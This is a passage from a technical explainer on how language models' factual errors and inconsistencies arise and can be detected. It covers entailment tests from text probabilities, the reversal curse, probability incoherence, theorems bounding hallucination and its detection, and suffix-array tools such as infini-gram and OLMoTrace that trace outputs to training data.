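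This argument is mostly about the link between words and the world, but checking whether statements are consistent requires less than that. An octopus that had never seen a bridge might still notice that people who write "It opened in 1931" rarely then write "It opened in 1913".

### What people leave unsaid

People usually avoid contradicting themselves and saying things that add nothing. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who says "I have two cats." That person is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which is contradictory, or "I have a cat", which is redundant. "One is orange" is a more natural continuation because it is consistent and new. The co-occurrence of sentences therefore carries some information about their meaning.

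*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) turns this idea into a proof. The proof starts with imaginary writers who pick each sentence at random from those they believe. Suppose half the writers believe that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1931 and half believe it opened in 1913. At each step, a writer is equally likely to state the year they believe, write "It opened before 1950", or stop.

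| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | It opened in 1931 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18 |
| It opened in 1931 | It opened before 1950 | 1/18 |
| It opened before 1950 | It opened before 1950 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18 |
| It opened before 1950 | It opened in 1931 | 1/18 |
| It opened in 1931 | It opened in 1913 | 0 |

For such authors, a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as "x x". If x entails y, everyone who believes x also believes y, so anyone who has written x can also write y. In the table, "1931" entails "before 1950" because "1931 before 1950" and "1931 1931" both have a probability of 1/18. "Before 1950" does not entail "1931", because authors who believe 1913 can write "before 1950" but not "1931".

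Real authors do not choose true sentences at random, so the main result uses a more realistic model of a cooperative speaker, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. The speaker prefers sentences that tell the listener more and cost less effort, where the cost might simply be length. After saying x, a speaker with beliefs w says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α × information that y adds after x − cost of y)

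The constant α sets the weight of information relative to cost. The listener absorbs everything the first time, so a sentence entailed by earlier ones adds no information.

To test whether x entails y, one calculates a score from four probabilities:

score = log p(x, y) − log p(x, stop) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, stop)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x and continues with y, and p(x, stop) is the probability that it consists of x alone. The first two terms compare adding y with stopping after x, which depends on both the information in y and the effort of saying it. The last two terms compare repeating y with stopping after y. Repeating y adds no information, so this second comparison depends only on effort, and subtracting it from the first leaves a measure of what y adds to x. If x entails y, then y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, and the score is zero.

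With invented probabilities, the test works like this for x = "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931":

| Second sentence y | Probability of y after x, divided by that of stopping | Probability of y after y, divided by that of stopping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened before 1950 | 0.05 | 0.05 | log 1 = 0 |
| It has four arches | 0.20 | 0.05 | log 4 = 1.4 |
| It opened in 1913 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | log 0.01 = −4.6 |

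The arches are new information, so their score is positive, while the contradiction's score is strongly negative. According to a later correction to the proof, a score near zero can also mean that y almost contradicts x. Few speakers believe both sentences in that case, but those few have much to gain from saying y, and the two effects can cancel out.

The proof assumes that the probabilities are exactly right. Counting sentences in the training data is a practical way to estimate them only for very short sentences. Merrill and colleagues calculated that sentences of four words would need about 10 billion training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and sentences of ten words about ten million times more. A neural model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but the test also requires p(y, y), the probability that y appears twice in a row. Such repetitions are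 so rare that a model can predict ordinary text well while estimating their probabilities badly. The test worked to some extent on an artificial language with seven possible utterances and simulated cooperative speakers, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that it would work on real language models.

### The test on real models

Two years later, the test did detect entailment in real models, but with its sign reversed. Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied it to the smallest and largest versions of six model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and its chat version. They used four collections of sentence pairs that crowd workers had written or labeled, and measured how well the score separated entailed from non-entailed pairs. Entailed pairs scored higher than pairs in which the second sentence was new information, although the theory predicted they would score lower. Once the researchers flipped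 the sign, the test performed above chance on all four collections and beat a baseline that used only sentence length.

Models that predicted text better generally did better on the flipped test. A 12-billion-parameter model's performance on three of the collections rose sharply after about one billion tokens of training. This suggests the ability comes from learning to predict text.

To explain the reversal, the researchers took six-sentence passages written by people, from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question-and-answer site, and checked whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth. Two classifiers flagged possible cases, and the researchers removed the mistaken ones by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections. They estimated that speakers who always avoid redundancy would produce such sentences about 0.001%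 of the time.

About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, often for emphasis. One reviewer whose beer came with a lemon in it added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, as when a detailed complaint about oysters ended with the reviewer "fairly disappointed" in them.

Repetition alone does not seem to explain the reversal. If people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, repeating the first sentence several times in the test should have corrected for this, but the sign stayed reversed. The researchers favor the explanation that a good argument makes its conclusion easier to process, so people willingly state conclusions that already follow from what they have said. They call this account preliminary and note that the models may instead misestimate the probabilities, in which case we could learn little from the reversal about how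 people write.

The right sign depends on the type of sentence, which is a serious problem for a checker. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia", and on pairs like these the original sign worked better. The wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so choosing the sign requires labeled examples.

The test may only be detecting shared words, since entailed sentences often share words with the sentence they follow from, and the baseline for length does not rule this out. Results on passive sentences suggest that shared words are not the full explanation. For example, "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", although each shares one name with the original. The flipped test performed above chance on such pairs.

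The experiment is fairly good evidence that text probabilities contain some information about entailment. It is weaker evidence about contradiction, because the main analysis grouped contradictory pairs with unrelated ones. It does not show that a model uses this information when it answers questions. The newest models tested date from 2023, and there appears to be no published replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The theory may also fit chatbots less well, because post-training changes their probabilities. Classifying a string as valid or invalid directly from its likelihood is a different method with its own theory.

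### Facts that work in only one direction

A consistent model also gives the same information when asked for it in a different way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that training often fails to produce even a simple form of this consistency. They trained versions of GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They used 30 paraphrases of each fact, always putting the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

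| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers prompted the model with a description that had appeared only after the name in its training data, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. But a model like GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training leaves in the weights.

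The same pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name in those successful cases, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is less certain than the one with invented facts because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names occurred in GPT-4's training data.

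This result is less surprising given how models are trained. A sentence that runs from A to B trains the model to predict B after A, but not A after B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that even the whole internet would not supply enough examples in both orders, because most facts are rare. They instead trained models on every text twice, once with the words reversed but the names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

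Such remedies may not teach the model a single fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines models trained to fill in hidden words, a method that can reduce the reversal curse. Its evidence suggests that these models store the two directions separately, and that they can answer the reverse question only if training required them to predict the first entity.

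A fair test must also use a reversal that follows from the original statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names is not always valid, and instead pairs each relation with its inverse, such as "is the parent of" with "is the child of".

By 2025 the gap between recalling a fact in its original direction and recalling it in reverse had narrowed considerably in leading models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete each fact from the preceding text, then asked about the facts it could complete. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

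They also found that in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and concluded that models hold the association in both directions but cannot always recall it. This may claim too much, because a multiple-choice question puts the missing name in the prompt, so the model can check each option in the direction it learned. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model only has to associate Oasis with the Boardwalk club, where the band first played.

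A wrong answer to a reversed question is therefore poor evidence that the training data lack the fact. If a model gives the wrong answer when asked which bridge Edith Marlow designed, its training data may still contain the sentence "The Arlen Bridge was designed by Edith Marlow."

### A claim and its negation

The probabilities that a model gives for related claims can also be inconsistent with each other. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors.

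In September 2026, some models still gave inconsistent probabilities to a claim and its negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable model, on 160 items with three possible labels each, which for most items were entailment, neutral and contradiction. For each label, they asked separately whether it was right and whether it was not right, which made 480 pairs of questions. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1, but when read from the model's first token, the sum was off by 0.293 on average. In 196 pairs, the model favored "no" for both questions, rejecting both a claim and its negation.

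When Qwen instead wrote out its probabilities as numbers, the average miss fell to 0.122. The model therefore has no single probability for a claim, and a checker's result can depend on which figure it uses. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, missed by 0.064. Qwen's step-by-step reasoning was turned off, so the results may not hold for the model as people normally use it.

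Other models largely avoid this problem. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that the probabilities from Google's Gemma also did so for dice rolls when both questions were in one prompt and the model could reason first. That test is easier because the model can get the second answer by subtracting the first from 1. Models can also confirm both an outdated fact and its replacement, and checking that a claim and its negation sum to 1 would miss this inconsistency.

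### Harder checks and rewordings

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a more demanding rule, the law of total probability. Suppose a travel site reports that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1931, and a model gives a probability of 0.8 that the site is careful. It puts the probability that the report is true at 0.9 if the site is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The overall probability should then be

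0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

If the model answers 0.70 when asked directly, its answers are incoherent. Potash asked seven models such questions in separate conversations, so that no model had its earlier answers in context, and worded some of the questions three ways. The gaps below are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

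| Model | Average gap | Variation with wording | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The last two columns come from a smaller set of questions and give large gaps more weight, so they are best compared between models, not with the first column. The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation summed to 1. The large gaps appeared when a model had to judge a hidden factor from verbal evidence and combine several claims.

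Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly vary with the wording of the question, so averaging over several wordings should reduce its gap. Gemini's gaps largely persist across wordings, and asking again would not remove them.

Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found that phrasing had no significant effect on the overall distribution of scores. A model could still do better on some facts and worse on others without changing that distribution, so their result does not show that each answer stays the same.

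Incoherence can also help to find errors. In every model that Potash tested, larger gaps correlated with less accurate answers, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly because two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. The models had all the relevant records in the prompt, though, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on facts they must recall from training. The method would also miss consistent errors. If a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 both directly and by way of the site's reliability, there is no gap to detect, even though the bridge opened in 1913.

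## What can be proved about detecting errors from training text alone

Coherence checks fail to catch consistent errors, which may be a weakness of that method or a limit on every method that relies on training text. Two kinds of theorem address this question. Some give a minimum error rate for models that predict their training text well. Others establish when a detector that learns only from true statements can work out whether a model ever makes an error. Both kinds assume that the training text contains no false statements.

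### Using a model to judge validity

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links the errors a model generates to the errors it would make when judging whether statements are valid. It starts with a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error, and assumes that all the training text is valid. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates is an error.

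Any such model can also act as a classifier that answers the question "Is this statement valid?" If there are E possible errors, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues score this classifier on an imaginary test. Half of the items are valid statements, in the same proportions as in the source of the training text, and half are errors picked evenly at random. If V is the number of valid statements and m is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong, then

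err ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The term V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one (ignoring leap years), but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so it needs a different version of the theorem. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability that the model gives the statements it accepts and the total that the source of the training text gives them.

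Suppose Arlen has ten residents, whose birthdays come up equally often. There are ten valid statements and 3,640 errors, so the threshold is 1/3,640. A model has learned eight of the birthdays. For each of the other two, it spreads a probability of 1/10 evenly over 365 dates, which gives each date 1/3,650, just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects every date for these two residents, including the correct ones. The two correct dates make up a tenth of the test, so m = 0.1. Both the model and the source give the eight accepted statements a total probability of 0.8, so δ = 0. The minimum error rate is 0.2 − 10/3,640 = 0.197, and the model's actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365 = 0.199.

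The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/E. That error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to m. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the source gives some probability to statements below the 1/E threshold, and a calibrated model must give those statements the same total probability. Each valid statement below the threshold has probability at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E, and the rest of the total goes to errors.

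A model that is not calibrated can escape the bound, for better or worse:

| What the model does about the two unknown birthdays | δ | Minimum error rate from the theorem | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its guesses over all dates | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| Never mentions them | 0.2 | none | 0 |
| Always gives the same wrong date for each person | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling down all of those probabilities would make the training text more likely, which is what pretraining optimizes for. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply the bound only to models that have not yet been post-trained. They point out that a program that answers from a database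 and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. They attribute the hallucinations that remain after post-training largely to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

They also note that the bound holds if "hallucination" means an output with no grounding in the training data. If all the training text is true, no document supports a false statement, so every error is ungrounded. This argument depends on clean data, since the answer 1931 in the bridge corpus is wrong but grounded. An ungrounded output can also be correct, because a model will occasionally guess an unseen birthday.

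### Facts that appear only once

A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has never read the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when he was born. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had calculated how often a calibrated model must make such errors in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

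The calculation requires the probability that the next birthday to come up is missing from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the share of training examples that occur exactly once, called singletons. It works because an example removed from the data at random can be treated as a new one, and the remaining data lack it only if it was a singleton.

For a person missing from the data, nothing in training depended on the correct date, so one can imagine drawing that date at random after training has finished. Any fixed set of "valid" and "invalid" verdicts on the 365 dates then does no better than a coin toss on average. If a share u of the birthdays that come up are missing from the data, the classifier gets at least about u/2 of its test wrong, and doubling this gives a minimum error rate of about u. With s for the share of singletons and N for the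 number of training examples, the full theorem is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance in which examples reached the training data. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. For a calibrated model, the formula gives somewhat less than that:

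| Birthday examples in the training data | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate with 20% singletons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

The 20% is also a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a corpus states the birthdays of 200,000 people once each and those of another 100,000 people eight times each. Singletons are then 20% of the million mentions, although two thirds of the people appear only once.

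Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorizes every birthday it reads and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is at most about s, so no theorem could guarantee a much higher rate.

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times in the training data, or about things that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Titles of research articles, for example, usually appear in several indexes and on their authors' web pages, so invented citations must have some other cause, perhaps limited capacity. A model may also make errors because it cannot represent a pattern in its data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction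 whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong half the time, no matter how much text it is trained on.

In a direct follow-up, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration avoids errors only if the model also stops saying anything new. They assume that only a limited number of statements are facts and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be among them. If there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, each unseen statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being a fact. So if a model can produce even one unseen statement, there is at least a 99.9% chance that it can produce a false one. By a related bound, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 98% of what the model says beyond its training data is false.

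Equal likelihood is a strong assumption. The five documents never state that the Arlen Bridge is younger than the town hall, but two of them together imply it, so that claim should be more likely than a random sentence about Napoleon. Das and Srivastava tested the idea on small models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges did not accept as reviews. This is weak evidence about facts, because the judges decided only whether a text was a review.

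### Unavoidable errors can still be detectable

A minimum error rate for models does not limit how accurate a detector can be. Suppose a detector flags every Arlen birthday that the model gives a probability below 1/3,640. If the model spreads its guesses evenly over the year, the detector flags every birthday the model generates for the two unknown residents. Of those birthdays, 364 in 365 are wrong, and everything the detector passes is right. The same threshold got a tenth of the imaginary test wrong because the two correct dates appear far more often in that test than in the model's output.

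This detector fails on the model that always gives the same wrong date, because that date has a probability of 1/10, as high as that of a birthday the model has learned. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) proves a related result for a broad class of regression models. Patterns in the training data can make such a model confident about cases that are not in the data, and no fixed confidence threshold then works for those cases. For example, if most bridges near Arlen opened in the 1930s, a model might confidently give a date in the 1930s for a bridge that its training data never mentions. A detector that can search the corpus would still find that no document gives the date.

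### A detector that sees only true statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could learn from true statements whether a model can produce false ones, which they call hallucinating. They use a theory of learning languages from examples that E. Mark Gold began in 1967. In this theory a "language" is any set of strings, and here it is the set of all true statements in one possible world. The detector has a numbered list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, but doesn't know which one is real. Mathematicians call a collection countable if it fits on such a list.

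Detection is a game that goes on forever:

1. An adversary secretly chooses a language K from the list. It also chooses a set G, which contains everything the model can output.
2. At each step, the adversary shows the detector one statement from K. It can use any order, but every statement in K must appear eventually.
3. The detector can check whether particular statements belong to G or to any language on the list. It then guesses whether G contains anything outside K.

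The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onward. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that step.

Whole numbers can stand in for statements. Let the first language be the multiples of 1, the second the multiples of 2, and so on, and let K be the even numbers. A model that outputs multiples of 4 makes no errors, but one that outputs multiples of 3 does. The detector can find the largest number that divides everything shown so far and guess that K consists of its multiples. At step t, it compares the model with this guess on the numbers from 1 to t.

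| Step | Number shown | Guess at K | Verdict on the multiples of 4 | Verdict on the multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | multiples of 12 | no errors | no errors (wrong) |
| 2 | 8 | multiples of 4 | no errors | no errors (wrong) |
| 3 | 6 | multiples of 2 | no errors | errors, since 3 is odd |
| 4 | 10 | multiples of 2 | no errors | errors, since 3 is odd |

The method always succeeds because the smallest number in K must eventually appear, and it divides all the others. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this collection as an example in which detection is impossible.

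*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives a collection of languages for which no detector works. One language contains all the positive whole numbers, and each of the others leaves out exactly one of them. Suppose the model can output any positive whole number. It makes no errors if K is the full set, and one error if K leaves out a number such as 7.

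The adversary can fool any detector by holding back one number at a time. It first shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, holding back 1. If it continued forever, K would be the set without 1, so a successful detector must at some point report errors. The adversary then shows 1 and holds back the smallest number it has not yet shown. When the detector reports errors again, as it eventually must, the adversary releases that number and holds back another. Every number eventually appears, so K is the full set and the model makes no errors, but the detector reports errors infinitely often. A detector could avoid this by not reporting errors, but it would then fail when a number really was missing.

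### Why detection is as hard as identification

In Gold's original game, the learner has to name K itself, and must again be right from some step onward. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a collection allows detection exactly when it allows this kind of identification.

In the easy half of the proof, a detector that can identify K compares the model's outputs with it, as in the example of multiples. The other half turns any working detector into an identifier. At each step, the identifier takes the languages it has reached on the list and keeps those that contain every statement it has received. It then runs the detector on each remaining language as if that language were a model's output, and picks the first one on the list in which the detector finds no errors.

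This works because the detector rules out the candidates that examples can't. The adversary eventually shows every true statement, so the identifier drops any candidate that lacks one. No example contradicts a candidate that contains all of K and some false statements, but the detector eventually reports those false statements.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which collections allow identification. Each language in the collection needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no strictly smaller language in the collection contains. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 alone is enough. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in the harder collection, because any finite set of numbers is contained in a smaller language that leaves out some other number. Few interesting collections meet the condition. Even the collection of regular languages, which simple pattern-matching programs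 can recognize, does not.

Generating true statements is much easier. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, some algorithm eventually produces only new strings from K. In the harder collection, the algorithm can always output the number one above the largest shown so far. Once the examples have passed the missing number, if there is one, every output is correct, though the algorithm may never determine whether a number was missing. It also produces only a narrow selection of the numbers it could correctly output. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that an algorithm can generate every unseen string in K, and nothing outside K, only when identification is possible.

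### What labeled errors add

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection, including the one with a missing number, if the detector also receives false statements with labels. In this version of the game, the adversary goes through every possible statement, true or false, and labels each one correctly. The detector reports no errors until it finds a statement labeled false that the model can produce. If such a statement exists, it eventually appears, and if none exists, the detector never raises a false alarm.

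Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. That support is limited, because the detector in the game can always wait for a statement's label before classifying it. People can label only a tiny fraction of what a model might write, so a practical detector has to generalize from labeled statements to new ones, and the theorem does not show that it can. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and whether the result holds when some labels are wrong.

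### How far the impossibility result reaches

The impossibility result concerns whether a model can ever produce a false statement. A user usually wants to know whether one particular answer is false, and the same game is easy for a single fixed statement. The detector calls the statement false until it appears among the examples, and true afterwards. Every true statement eventually appears, so the verdict is right from some step onward for any collection.

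This rule amounts to searching the training data, and it works only because the data are infinite. With a finite corpus, it treats anything absent as false, so it wrongly rejects the claim that Edith Marlow designed the bridge.

The theorem also requires guesses that are eventually always right. It does not rule out a detector that is right 95% of the time, or one that scores most errors above most correct answers, so how well real detectors work has to be measured. The result also depends on the list of possible worlds. If background knowledge shortens the list until each remaining world has a tell-tale, detection becomes possible.

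Some of the game's other simplifications make the impossibility result more convincing because they favor the detector, which has unlimited computing power and sees no false examples. The adversary's control over the order of the examples works against the detector, but Karbasi and colleagues say their results also hold for examples drawn at random. The game has no prompts, though they expect it could include them. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes a 1994 version of Gold's game by Jain in which false examples never stop but their density is limited.

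### Counting errors instead of forbidding them

A model that errs only on outputs 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 19 errors in its first million outputs. Its error rate falls toward zero, but the errors never stop, so it hallucinates by the standard of the detection game. Two papers from 2026 study generators that may err in this way.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that some collections of languages cannot be generated with finitely many errors but can be with infinitely many, even if the long-run error rate must be zero. For every rate above zero, up to and including 100%, they also construct a collection that an algorithm can generate at that error rate but no lower. All these collections are uncountable, meaning that their languages cannot be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's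 algorithm already makes only finitely many errors.

For countable collections, allowing rare errors can let an algorithm cover more of the language K. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, consider an adversary that permanently withholds part of K from the examples. Even if the examples cover almost none of K, the paper's algorithm can produce nearly all of it while its error rate falls to zero. The best previous guarantee for algorithms that eventually stop making errors was half the share of K that the examples cover, which in this case is close to nothing.

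Both papers are about generators, but Karbasi and colleagues raise the same idea for detectors. They ask whether a detector could at least determine if the density of a model's errors exceeds some threshold. This is easy for the model that can output any whole number. At most one of its infinitely many possible outputs is wrong, so the density of errors is zero whether or not K leaves out a number. A detector can therefore report that the density is below the threshold without ever determining which case holds. Their paper leaves open whether this is true for other collections.

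## Searching the training corpus for an answer and for the source of an error

The theorems about detection assume an endless supply of true statements. A real corpus is finite and contains errors, but anyone with a copy can search it for a model's answer. If the answer is wrong, they can also search for the mistake to see whether the model could have learned it from the corpus.

### How a suffix array finds a phrase

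Search tools use an index because reading trillions of tokens for every query would be far too slow. The index can take days to build, but it makes each later search fast. One such index is the suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the suffix that starts there. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text.

Suppose a corpus consists of the last three words of each of the five Arlen documents:

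opened in 1931 opened in 1931 opened in 1931 opened in 1913 built in 1925

It has 15 words and therefore 15 suffixes. In alphabetical order, with numbers before letters, they are:

| Place in the sorted list | How the suffix begins | Its position in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1913 | 12 |
| 2 | 1925 | 15 |
| 3–5 | 1931 | 9, 6, 3 |
| 6 | built in 1925 | 13 |
| 7 | in 1913 | 11 |
| 8 | in 1925 | 14 |
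| 9–11 | in 1931 | 8, 5, 2 |
| 12 | opened in 1913 | 10 |
| 13–15 | opened in 1931 | 7, 4, 1 |

The right-hand column is the suffix array. Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other, so all occurrences of a phrase form one block. To count "opened in 1931", a program first looks at the middle of the list, place 8. The suffix there begins "in 1925", which comes before "opened", so the program can ignore places 1 to 8. The middle of the rest is place 12, "opened in 1913", which also comes before the phrase. That leaves places 13 to 15, which all match, so the count is three. Each step halves the list, so a corpus of a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. Real indexes also put a marker between documents, so that a phrase such as "1931 opened" can't match across two of them.

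Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for several public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Their index needs 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the array. Indexing the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama took one machine with 128 processors about two days and 10 terabytes of disk space. Counting a phrase then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

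They also used the index to predict text. Their program finds the longest ending of a prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then counts which tokens follow it there. On text written by people, it favored the correct next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token phrases. It was good at completing common expressions and names that had already begun, but not at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name. Matching a prompt's wording is apparently a poor way to find the fact needed to complete it.

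### From an answer to matching documents

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses infini-gram to compare a model's answer with the model's whole training corpus. In the version that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe, the corpus for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. This includes the midtraining and post-training data. The tool works in five steps:

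1. It finds every maximal matching span, which is a stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the corpus and is not part of a longer match. A span can't run past the end of a sentence or line, or contain half a word.
2. It keeps the rarest spans, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. For each of these spans, it fetches up to 10 passages that contain it. If there are more than 10, it picks 10 at random.
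4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives a document a higher score if it contains more of the query's words, especially the uncommon ones. The query is the user's question together with the answer.

Finding the spans takes the most computing. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the tool's speed test, contains more than 100,000 possible spans, but because the list is sorted, the program doesn't have to look up each one. For each token, it looks up the text from that token to the end of the answer. The corpus usually doesn't contain this text, but in the sorted list it would come next to the suffix that shares the most opening words with it. In the toy corpus, "opened in 1932" would come after place 15, where the suffix begins "opened in 1931", so the longest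 match is "opened in".

Each token of the answer requires one lookup in each of the index's 12 parts. A lookup takes about 40 steps with two disk reads each, so each token requires about 960 reads. The disks can perform 80,000 reads a second. On 98 real conversations, the first three stages of the process took 4.46 seconds on average.

The filter multiplies the frequencies of a span's tokens in the corpus and keeps the spans with the lowest products. This favors long spans and unusual words. With invented frequencies, "The Arlen Bridge" might score 0.05 × 0.0000001 × 0.0001, or 5 in 10 trillion. The phrase "in the middle of the" is longer but might score 3 in 10 billion, because all its words are common. The filter would therefore keep the bridge's name first. When the developers switched from keeping the longest spans to keeping the rarest, the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant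 rose from 57.1% to 64.3%.

The relevance ratings go from 0, for a document on another topic, to 3, for a direct match in topic and scope. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the final version, giving the top-ranked documents an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. It gave 63.3% of the top-ranked documents a 2 or 3, so more than a third were too general or off topic. A human expert who rated an earlier version gave slightly higher ratings than GPT-4o, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.73.

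Even a score of 3 means only that the document is about the right subject. A page stating that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1913 would probably get a 3 even if the model's answer was 1931. Liu and colleagues, who made OLMoTrace, warn users not to treat the documents as supporting evidence or citations for the output, or as its cause. They suggest fact-checking with the tool by opening the document and considering where it came from. For instance, OLMoTrace finds a word-for-word match in the corpus for a model's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and it often links to the original web page.

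### What a match can and cannot show

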